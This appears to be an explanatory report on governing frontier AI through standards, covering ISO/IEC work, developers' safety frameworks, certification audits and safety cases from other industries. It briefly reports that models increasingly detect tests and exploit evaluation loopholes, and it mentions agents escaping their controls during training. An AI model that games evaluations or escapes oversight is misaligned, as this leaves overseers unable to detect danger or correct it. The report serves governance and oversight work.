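# Governing frontier AI with standards borrowed from other countries and industries

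## What technical standards do and which are missing for frontier AI

A technical standard is a published document that gives requirements or guidance for a product, a process or an organisation. Standards specify the thread on a bolt, the size of a bank card and the wiring of a plug. Most are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. The best-known organisations that write them, called standards bodies, are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private institutions in which national delegations have equal votes. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. In the United States, much of the guidance on AI comes from a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

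Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which may pose severe risks to public safety. Lawmakers often define it by a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because compute is easier to measure than risk. The models above any threshold keep changing, which makes it hard to write lasting standards for them.

Whether frontier AI has any standards depends on how "standard" is defined. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) follows ISO and IEC in defining a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. Very little material about frontier AI meets that definition, but there is plenty if one also counts rules from business consortia and open-source communities, as some scholars do.

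The documents that developers themselves rely on, called frontier safety frameworks, fall outside the strict definition of a standard because each is written by one company and no outside body has to agree to it. A framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability (help with building a biological weapon, say) at which the company promises stronger protection. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had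 begun to turn parts of it into law.

### Organisations, processes and products

ISO 9001, the common standard for quality management, is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs itself. If a door hinge factory is certified to ISO 9001, an auditor has found that it sets quality goals, keeps records, deals with complaints and reviews its own performance. The standard does not specify how much weight a hinge should carry.

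A process standard covers one activity. A dairy that pasteurises milk by the usual method heats it to at least 72 °C for 15 seconds, and an inspector can check this in the temperature log. A performance standard applies to the finished product. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of shipping containers, for which builders and testers need only a standard that sets dimensions and performance requirements.

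Performance standards are the hardest to write for AI models. Some of the properties that matter show up only after release, when people use a model in settings its developer did not foresee. The methods for testing advanced models are also still changing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Tests of physical products such as hinges don't have this problem, because a hinge doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. Standards for a company's practices are easier to write, but a buyer or regulator who relies on them learns more about how the company works than about what its model can do.

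Companies need little persuading to adopt a standard when their products cannot work without it, as with railways and a common gauge. Roberts and Ziosi point out that AI models have few such needs. Most AI standards instead deal with harm to other people, and companies have weaker reasons to adopt those unless regulators or customers press them to or their reputation is at stake.

### From criteria to consequence

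Checking whether an organisation meets a standard takes more than the standard itself, as the hinge factory shows. The standard provides the criteria, here the clauses of ISO 9001. An assessor, usually a certification company, visits the factory and compares what it finds with the clauses. To vouch for the assessor, a national accreditation body examines the certification company and formally recognises it as competent and impartial, which is called accreditation. The assessor then issues a certificate or a report. The result has a consequence for the factory. Perhaps a large door manufacturer buys only from certified suppliers, so a factory that fails loses the order. The checking itself, whether by test, inspection, audit or certification, is called conformity assessment.

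Each link in the chain can fail separately. If the criteria call only for "appropriate" measures, two honest assessors can reach different conclusions. If the assessor isn't accredited, outsiders may not know whether it is competent and independent of the client. A certificate shows only that the company passed, while a report can also state how much the assessor saw and how far a reader should trust the conclusion (the assurance level). If a company faces no consequences for failing, the other links have little effect.

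For frontier AI, the last two links, certification and consequences, are especially weak. Experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed pointed out that language models change constantly, so a certificate for a model might lose its value soon after it is issued; certifying the organisation might work better. In many industries, one dominant buyer can force its suppliers to get certified. But developers sell general-purpose models to every sector, and no single customer has that power over them.

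RAND, an American policy research organisation, has outlined alternative ways to govern frontier AI security. These include a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies firms that comply, and, more loosely, self-regulation with closer cooperation between government and industry. Authorisation would probably give developers the strongest incentive to comply, since those without it would lose the federal government as a customer.

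### How a law takes up a standard

A legislature can copy the text of a standard into the statute. Everyone can then read the duty, but changing it requires another law, which is a drawback in a field where two-year-old testing methods may already be out of date.

More often the law incorporates a standard by reference, meaning that it points to a document somebody else wrote. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in an essay on standards for very advanced AI, explain that legislators then spend less time on technical questions they are poorly placed to judge, and that a standards body can revise its text faster than a parliament can. (If the law names a particular edition, though, that edition continues to apply until the law is amended.) They also note that standards bodies are unelected, that industry employees are heavily represented in them, and that a copy of a standard can cost hundreds of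 dollars, although standards incorporated into American regulations are free to view.

A safe harbour is less strict, because a company may choose not to follow the standard but must then prove that it has met its duty another way. If it does follow the standard, it gets legal protection or the law treats it as having met its duty. Harmonised standards in the European Union, which standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, work in much this way. The weakest option is a duty to consider, under which a developer must take a standard into account, or explain how it has done so, but need not follow it.

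Standards can also matter where no statute mentions them. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission had repeatedly implied that following independent standards might help a company show that it obeyed the laws the commission enforces. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also encourages countries to base their technical rules on international standards where these exist, with broad exceptions. The WTO formally recognises several standards bodies, including ISO and IEC, but a consortium of AI companies has no such standing.

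According to O'Keefe and colleagues, standards in the United States tend to develop in four steps. First, safety experts in an industry informally converge on good practice. A private standards body then turns some of that practice into a standard through a formal procedure with rights of appeal. Next, the government passes a law for which the standard is suitable and incorporates the standard. Finally, international bodies try to reconcile different countries' versions. Frontier AI is still mostly at the start of this process.

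### What exists for frontier AI so far

By late 2026 no standards body had finished a standard written for frontier AI models. The closest work is in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence. When Roberts and Ziosi wrote, 45 countries participated in it and 25 observed. Its published documents cover AI in general: a vocabulary, guidance on risk, a management-system standard (ISO/IEC 42001), and since November 2025 an overview of how to test AI systems, iTeh's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025).

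That overview belongs to a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119, in which Part 8 comes closest to frontier models. According to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, it will cover how to assess the quality, including the safety, of generative AI systems that take in text and produce text. The methods are benchmarking, which scores a system against a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. In June 2026 ISO still listed Part 8 at stage 20.00, which means that the project was on the committee's programme and a working group had a draft. National members still had to comment and vote before publication, so SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*, on the subcommittee's meeting in April 2026, was premature in describing Part 8 as the first international standard of its kind. Even when finished, it will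 be a technical specification, which ISO uses where there is not yet technical consensus.

Part 8 will apply to both a shop's customer-service chatbot and a frontier model. It covers only text, whereas many current worries are about agents that take actions on computers. It would give assessors of frontier models some shared methods, but nothing in ISO's description of its scope suggests it will set a level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

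Other items are no further along. Work on Part 7, which covers red teaming in general, began in April 2025, and *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, still listed it as a work item in May 2026. A separate proposal covers the evaluation and ethical use of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models*, a page from the Serbian standards institute ISS, shows that the proposal had reached stage 10.60, the close of members' voting on whether to start the project, in December 2025.

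The item whose title fits best is also the newest. It concerns the safety of AI models, systems and applications, and is still a preliminary work item, a stage before formal proposal. Its leader is James Gealy, a former spacecraft test engineer who works for SaferAI, a French non-profit. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the page for a podcast recorded in May, lists him as editor of Part 8 and co-editor of the AI risk management standard that the European bodies are preparing. It is a little alarming that one person at a small organisation works on all three, evidently because few people in the field have both the knowledge and the time.

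Governments have meanwhile been producing best practice, which takes less time than a formal standard because it doesn't require a vote. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, belongs to an international network of ten such institutes. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that the network had completed its first guidance document, on evaluation. In October, NIST and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for frontier developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing. The agencies drew these largely from existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

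The British government's own experts regard formal technical standards for frontier AI as something for the future. On 12 October, after the prime minister promised in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute thinks progress has outpaced several of the practices that developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development itself. It wants to work with companies on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and says it does not want to mandate requirements. The same month, Britain and Canada agreed to collaborate on interoperable standards for AI security, which also have yet to be written, in a text reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

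### Should standards bodies try to keep up?

Roberts and Ziosi asked how much of this slowness comes from how the standards bodies work. They held 50 semi-structured interviews with people who write AI standards in the traditional bodies, people in rival institutions such as business consortia, and people in government and industry who would have to adopt the standards. They chose a varied group of interviewees, partly because standards-makers have an interest in seeing more standards. They focused on fairness and bias in large language models to keep the subject manageable.

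An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, so Part 7, the red-teaming document begun in April 2025, would be due between October 2026 and April 2028. ISO and IEC have quicker procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation write a specification and submit it for approval. But these are still slow compared with AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own preferences adopted.

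Civil society groups, small firms and countries of the Global South are under-represented in standard-setting, and one interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some large technology companies place experts in several national committees at once, which gives them more influence because each country has one vote. Yet several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were reportedly largely absent, so the process lacks some of the relevant knowledge. Bringing in more people slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions on which the others had nearly agreed.

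From this, Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should limit themselves to "trailing-edge" problems, which are well established, and write fairly high-level documents about procedures and management. "Leading-edge" questions, such as how to test for a new ability, should go to faster institutions, either AI safety institutes or consortia such as MLCommons, which builds benchmarks. The standards bodies would partner with these institutions, which would fill in the technical detail.

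One alternative is for new organisations to replace ISO altogether, as happened with internet standards. But internet companies needed common protocols to connect at all, and AI companies have no comparable reason to agree on safety. Another is for ISO to work faster, but this could damage the careful consensus procedure that gives its documents their authority, and ISO would probably still be slower than the newer institutions.

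The finding that standards bodies struggle with values may not carry over to security, because countries disagree far less about protecting models from theft than they do about the principles of fairness. One interviewee noted, for example, that a system following an American rule of thumb on hiring rates would be illegal to deploy in Britain. The findings on speed and participation depend less on the subject. The researchers acknowledge that there are no public data on who adopts which standards, so their finding that adoption is low rests on what interviewees told them.

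A harder objection is that by the time a problem is settled enough for ISO, the models that raised it are no longer the most capable ones, so standardising only what is settled comes close to never standardising frontier AI. Legislators may also act before standards are ready. O'Keefe and colleagues feared that the law would overlook good safety practices because nobody had refined and legitimised them in time. They estimated that building a body that could do this would take several years, so they wanted the investment to start early.

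Peter Cihon, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, replied to their essay that standards rarely influence the leading companies and usually spread those companies' good practices to everyone else. He still thought a dedicated body for AI safety standards could make sense as an exception.

The policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) develops the objection by proposing that state institutes set standards. These institutes have technical staff and a public mandate, which a consortium of companies lacks, and they could work in smaller groups of countries. The brief rates a group of ten like-minded countries and the European Union high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. It rates a body with SC 42's worldwide membership low on responsiveness and expertise but high on legitimacy. These ratings are judgements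 rather than measurements, but they show where the brief differs from Roberts and Ziosi, who would have the institutes supply technical detail beneath standards that ISO writes. Under the brief's plan, a group of institutes could agree safety thresholds for frontier models and call them a standard, with or without ISO.

Events since then support Roberts and Ziosi on ISO, whose relevant projects are under way but unfinished. Some of the cooperation they hoped for has begun. MLCommons reports that it is contributing to Part 8, and the British standards body, BSI, cites the testing practice of AI safety institutes in its rationale for the work. But their division of labour needs intermediaries whose output somebody can check and enforce, and the 2026 guidance is voluntary, with no accredited assessor and no penalty. The objection about timing therefore stands, and companies and governments that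 want a standard for frontier AI today have to use one written for another purpose.

### Where borrowed standards come from

A legislature or developer that needs a standard for frontier AI can adopt rules written in another country. It can also adapt a standard from another industry, as American agencies did when they adapted guidance on cybersecurity incidents to runaway AI agents. A third option is a standard for AI in general, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which a hospital with a scheduling tool can use as readily as the developer of a frontier model.

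Whichever country or industry a standard comes from, its usefulness for governing frontier AI depends on what it requires, what somebody had to change or add to make it fit frontier AI, and who could check whether a developer follows it, and with what evidence.

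## General risk-management standards applied to frontier developers

Standards written for every kind of organisation are the easiest to borrow because they already cover AI developers. The broadest is ISO 31000, on risk management, which a shipping line can use to manage the risk of rising fuel prices and a hospital can use to manage the risk of infections. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, keeps the structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice on AI. Both contain recommendations rather than requirements, so certifiers don't issue certificates for following them.

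Frontier developers have written safety frameworks in their own vocabulary. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in October 2025, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards. Ziosi and colleagues chose these five frameworks because they were among the longest established, not because they thought them the best.

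### From criteria to treatment

The process in ISO 31000 starts with risk criteria, which an organisation uses to judge how much a risk matters. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends deciding in advance how to measure consequences and likelihood, how to combine them into a level of risk, and how to handle several risks that occur together. A hospital buying software that reads X-rays might decide that it will accept one missed tumour in 500 scans but not five.

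Frontier developers use capability thresholds in place of risk criteria. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, whereas a risk criterion describes how much harm is tolerable and how likely it may be. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers seldom explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic came closest, by explaining that its AI Safety Levels loosely follow the American government's biosafety levels for laboratories. It is also unclear whether a company's thresholds are comparable across risks, such as whether Anthropic's fourth level for weapons represents the same amount of danger as its fourth level for automated AI research.

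The next step is identification, in which the organisation finds and describes the risks it can reasonably foresee. ISO 31000 lists things to examine rather than specific risks, including sources of risk, possible events, effects on different groups of people and the limits of the organisation's own knowledge. Developers' frameworks mostly skip this search and start from a fixed list, typically biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI publishes its conditions for including a risk, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable is awkward because it excludes dangers that nobody has learned to measure, whereas an organisation following ISO 31000 would record them along with the uncertainty. Meta searches more than most, holding workshops with outside experts to look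 for new threats.

Analysis then estimates how likely each risk is and how severe the harm would be. For frontier developers this mostly means model evaluations, which test what a model can do. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions about failed laboratory experiments correctly, up from 50% for the previous model. To turn that result into a level of risk, the developer also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them lack only this knowledge, and how many victims there might be. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks leave this step implicit and rarely explain how a developer combines the results of several tests. A method for getting from test results to a level of risk is probably the most valuable thing the standards could add, but it is also the hardest to supply because nobody has good figures for most of these quantities.

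AI developers sometimes save work by comparing a new model with an older one they have already assessed. Medical device makers do something similar, but their risk standard, ISO 14971, requires them to first examine systematically how the differences between two devices could affect the hazards. The memo found no clear sign that AI developers examine differences between models this way.

The fourth step is risk evaluation, which in ISO's vocabulary means comparing the results of the analysis with the criteria and deciding what to do, not testing a model. The organisation might do nothing, add safeguards, keep the existing ones or investigate further. Meta's framework has a clear version of this step, in which the company decides whether to release the model, not release it or stop developing it. ISO also recommends that an organisation record each evaluation and have the right level of management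 validate it. Several developers send these decisions to senior staff, but their frameworks rarely describe what information those people see.

Treatment, the last step, means changing the risk by removing its source, making it less likely or limiting the damage. An organisation should justify its choice of treatment, plan how to carry it out, check that it works and decide whether the remaining (residual) risk is acceptable. The frameworks list many safeguards, but OpenAI's is one of the few that also explain how the company will select them and judge whether they are sufficient.

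All five steps depend on who is responsible for them. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate body accountable for overseeing that work. Developers divide the work in various ways. At Anthropic, for example, a Responsible Scaling Officer decided with the chief executive whether certain safeguards were sufficient and shared plans with the board. The standards treat committing enough money and staff time to risk management as a minimum, but most of the developers' frameworks make no such commitment.

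### What the frameworks have and the standards lack

Ziosi and colleagues also found useful features in the frameworks that the general standards lack. Capability thresholds, despite their faults, tie a test result to a decision. The frameworks also contain triggers for deeper testing. Microsoft, for example, runs a full assessment only if it first finds early signs of a dangerous ability, which saves effort when there are many models and many risks. Some developers have channels for reporting serious incidents, and some provide for outside organisations to test their models. The frameworks' safeguards are also more specific than those in the general standards. ISO/IEC 23894, for example, has little on filters against misuse or on releasing a model in stages.

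The contrast on incidents is less sharp than it looks, because the memo leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, which has controls on reporting concerns and telling users about incidents. The comparison also relies on published documents, and Ziosi and colleagues accept that developers may do more internally than they publish. Anthropic has since replaced the framework used in the comparison.

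One recommendation is for future standards to combine ISO's systematic procedure with the thresholds and triggers in frontier developers' own frameworks. This would make the frameworks easier to follow and compare. It wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because ISO leaves that figure to each organisation and the developers have not supplied one.

### Harm to people or effects on objectives

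ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. Under this definition, a developer that wants to lead the market could rank a competitor releasing first as a greater risk than somebody using its model to make a pathogen.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes only the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. For the content, it prefers ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a company's commercial objectives aren't part of the definition.

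The choice of standard also affects what counts as dealing with a risk. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can transfer a risk to another party or knowingly accept it. If a developer buys insurance against lawsuits over a biological attack, its own losses would be smaller, but the attack would kill just as many people. Ziosi and colleagues therefore use the term "mitigation" instead of "treatment", and count only measures that reduce the harm itself. Under Guide 51, an organisation also first makes the design safe, then adds guards, and only then relies on warnings to users. It evaluates risk both before and after applying safeguards.

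Guide 51 is a better fit for frontier AI in principle, but it is harder to apply. It starts from a product's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Both lists are short for an electric saw, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and Ziosi and colleagues list the handling of misuse among their open problems. The guide also needs an estimate of probability, which developers can avoid making by using capability thresholds. They call these thresholds a proxy for risk, because a threshold shows that harm is possible but doesn't account for the circumstances. For example, the danger from a model changes if a terrorist group recruits a trained virologist, even though the model's test scores stay the same.

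They are also uneasy about marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds to a baseline. Developers use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If five releases in a row each raise the chance of an attack by 10% over the one before, the chance rises by about 61% in total. European transport regulators also compare risks, but they require a new system to add no risk compared with the best existing one.

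Independent checking is another open problem. IEC 31010, a standard on risk assessment techniques, calls for independent review but gives little guidance on how to obtain it. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication. They sort the open problems by cause and name who should work on each, but deliberately offer no solutions.

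### Scoring twelve frameworks

SaferAI, the French non-profit where James Gealy works, has also graded the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from an earlier proposal for adapting practices in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths.

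A company scores 0% on a criterion missing from its framework, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns less than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher first scored three of the groups and a second scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published a rationale for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see the reasoning behind any score they disagree with.

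Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best passage from any competitor on every criterion would score 54%. Such copying would raise governance scores the most, from a median of 20% to 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can take governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier models are still being developed. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

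No company stated its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. xAI and OpenAI specified how severe a harm would have to be, but not what probability of it they would accept. xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. For OpenAI, a harm was severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

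These scores measure companies' documents, and a company's practices can be better or worse than what it has written. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company earns credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that uses a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

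SaferAI also has a stake in the results because it helped to write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. Three of the six also helped to write the proposal behind the criteria. A framework drafted with SaferAI's advice would tend to do well on SaferAI's criteria even if the marking were fair. Three of SaferAI's staff also worked on the Oxford memo, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The specific findings are more reliable than the total scores, because anyone can check whether a framework mentions internal audit.

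### ISO/IEC 42001 and its controls

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements that an outside auditor can check an organisation against. These are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same order as in ISO 9001. Under clause 4, the organisation defines which of its activities and AI systems the management system covers. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Most of the risk management is in clause 6, which requires the organisation to set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, and assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and documents. Under clause 8, the organisation carries out its plans and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation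 to correct what has gone wrong.

An annex adds 38 controls, which are specific measures on subjects such as data, testing, suppliers and information for users. They include a process for reporting concerns about an AI system and a plan for telling users about incidents. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* points out that a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27001, covers technical security controls. The organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls in the annex. It compares its own measures with them and writes a "statement of applicability", which gives a reason for each control it includes or leaves out.

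Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The standard also contains no list of dangerous capabilities, required test, pass mark or maximum level of risk. A certified company must have criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but it writes those criteria itself. This freedom lets a hospital and a frontier developer use the same standard, but it also means the standard doesn't constrain either of them very much.

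### How a certification audit works

Certifiers of management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which divides the first audit into two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage two. In stage two, they interview staff and check for evidence that they follow the documents. If the company's procedure requires a risk assessment before every release, the auditors might pick six releases out of 40 and ask to see the assessments. If one is missing, they record a nonconformity. The company must correct a major nonconformity before it gets the certificate, but it needs only a credible plan for correcting a minor one.

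A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit and do a full audit at the end. For example, the previous cycle of Google's ISO 9001 certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2026) ended in June 2024, and the current one runs to June 2027, with surveillance audits along the way.

Because auditors see only a sample, a certificate supports only a limited conclusion. EY CertifyPoint (2026) warns on a different Google certificate, for energy management, that it offers no "assurance on the performance of the organization". The same caution applies to AI. Auditors who find all six risk assessments on file learn that the company writes risk assessments, but not whether it judged the risks correctly.

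ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. It covers the competence of auditors, the time an audit should take and the contents of the certificate. Before that, accreditation bodies had no common standard for deciding whether a certifier knew enough about AI. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates credible certification from the standard's publication, which would mean that Google's and Anthropic's first certificates came too early to count as credible. Even under the new rules, an auditor competent to check an AI management system may be unable to judge a test of a model's biological knowledge.

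### Which developers hold a certificate

Google Cloud announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 18 December 2024, in a post by its head of risk and compliance (Manfra, 2024). On 13 January 2025, Anthropic announced a certificate from Schellman Compliance, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft's certificate covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot (Enterprise AI World, *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*).

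It is less clear whether OpenAI has ISO/IEC 42001 certification. StackPosture, an anonymous website, marked a certificate for OpenAI as verified in June 2026. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists only security and privacy programmes, and its *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards. The claim is doubtful without confirmation from OpenAI.

| Developer | What its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers | SaferAI's score for its framework |
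|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; the announcement names no products or teams | 34% |
| OpenAI | No certificate on its own lists | 33% |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | 20% (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | 18% |

A certificate's scope matters more than the fact of having one. Google's certificate is for products that customers use, and the list does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the models and wrote the safety framework. Microsoft's covers how Microsoft manages a service that includes OpenAI's models, not how OpenAI trained them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope for Anthropic's certificate, although Anthropic offers the certificate itself through its Trust Center. A certificate can have a narrower scope that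 includes the models. IBM, whose models are well behind the frontier, obtained one for the management system of its Granite family of open models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

Certified companies don't consistently get higher scores from SaferAI. OpenAI has no certificate but scores about as well as Anthropic, which has one, while Google and Microsoft are certified and score close to the median. Four companies are too few to prove anything, and auditors look at different evidence from researchers who read frameworks. Still, a company can evidently get certified without publishing a detailed safety framework.

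### A model close to a biological threshold

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that cover model development. Both set their threshold for biological misuse at enough help for someone with a biology degree to make a known pathogen, and each has a new model close to that threshold. Each model scores slightly below human experts on questions about failed experiments. In a trial at each company, volunteers who used the model planned laboratory work somewhat better than those who used a search engine, but there were too few volunteers to be sure the difference was real.

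Both companies need a good deal of paperwork before they can release anything.

| Step | What both must document | What each can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | How it separates acceptable from unacceptable risk | The amount of harm that counts as severe, and whether to state a probability |
| Analysis | Its method and its results | Which tests to run, on how many people, and whether to involve outsiders |
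| Evaluation | How the results compare with the criteria | The baseline, and what to do if the evidence is inconclusive |
| Treatment | Its plan, its reasons for including or omitting controls, and management's acceptance of the residual risk | Which safeguards to use, how strong they must be, and whether to release the model |

Alder counts more than 100 deaths as severe harm, the figure in xAI's framework. Birch uses thousands of deaths or grave injuries, as OpenAI does. Analysts at both companies think the most likely attack would kill about 400 people and injure few others. That is severe under Alder's criteria, but Birch can put it in a lower category. Alder also compares its model with a world in which no such model exists. Birch compares its own with a competitor's model that is already on sale, and finds little difference.

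Alder treats an inconclusive trial as if the threshold had been crossed, so it delays the release and recruits more volunteers. Birch adds a filter for questions about pathogens. A vice-president signs a form accepting the residual risk, and the company starts selling the model the following Monday.

When the auditors return for their next surveillance visit, perhaps eight months later, both companies' files are complete. The auditors could record a nonconformity if Birch's vice-president had signed the form after the release, or if Birch's own procedure required a larger trial and nobody ran one. They could also ask why Birch sets its threshold at thousands of deaths. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical threshold that Birch must meet, so both companies keep their certificates.

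The audit could do more if Birch had written its published safety framework into the management system. The auditors would then check whether Birch kept its public promises, using internal records that outside readers of the framework never see. However, Birch also decides whether to include the framework in the system.

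## Safety cases and reliability targets from nuclear power, aviation and other engineering

Birch kept its certificate because ISO/IEC 42001 let it decide for itself what was safe enough. In several dangerous industries, a company has to defend that decision to someone who can question it. It does so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

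*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations in 1992 and for railways in 1994. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing the argument as a diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

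Suppose a company claims that the crew of its gas platform would survive a fire. It argues that everyone can reach a protected room in ten minutes, and that the room withstands fire for two hours, long enough for lifeboats to evacuate them. Its evidence is a record of timed drills and a furnace test on the walls. The claim applies in a specific context, say a crew of 120 and waves low enough to launch the boats. If the company later adds 40 beds, its test reports are still accurate but may no longer support the claim. The company therefore has to keep the safety case up to date until it dismantles the platform.

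Where the law requires a safety case, a company chooses its own design and has to show that it is safe, whereas a conventional rule would specify details such as the thickness of walls. Safety cases are useful when a technology is too new for detailed rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar requirement for frontier developers, who would have to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

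British regulators judge whether something is safe enough by asking whether its risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which requires a company to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, the severity of that harm would seem infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases the problem. It's hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. Somebody has to put a finite figure on the harm first, or set a probability above which the developer may not proceed.

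### Integrity levels

Some engineering standards set numerical reliability targets. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level applies to one safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high. If the function operates less than about once a year, the level limits the chance that it fails when needed. If the function operates more often or continuously, the level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

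| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers work out the required safety integrity level (SIL) from the risk. If pressure in a tank would become dangerously high once every ten years, and the company will tolerate one rupture every 20,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which corresponds to SIL 3.

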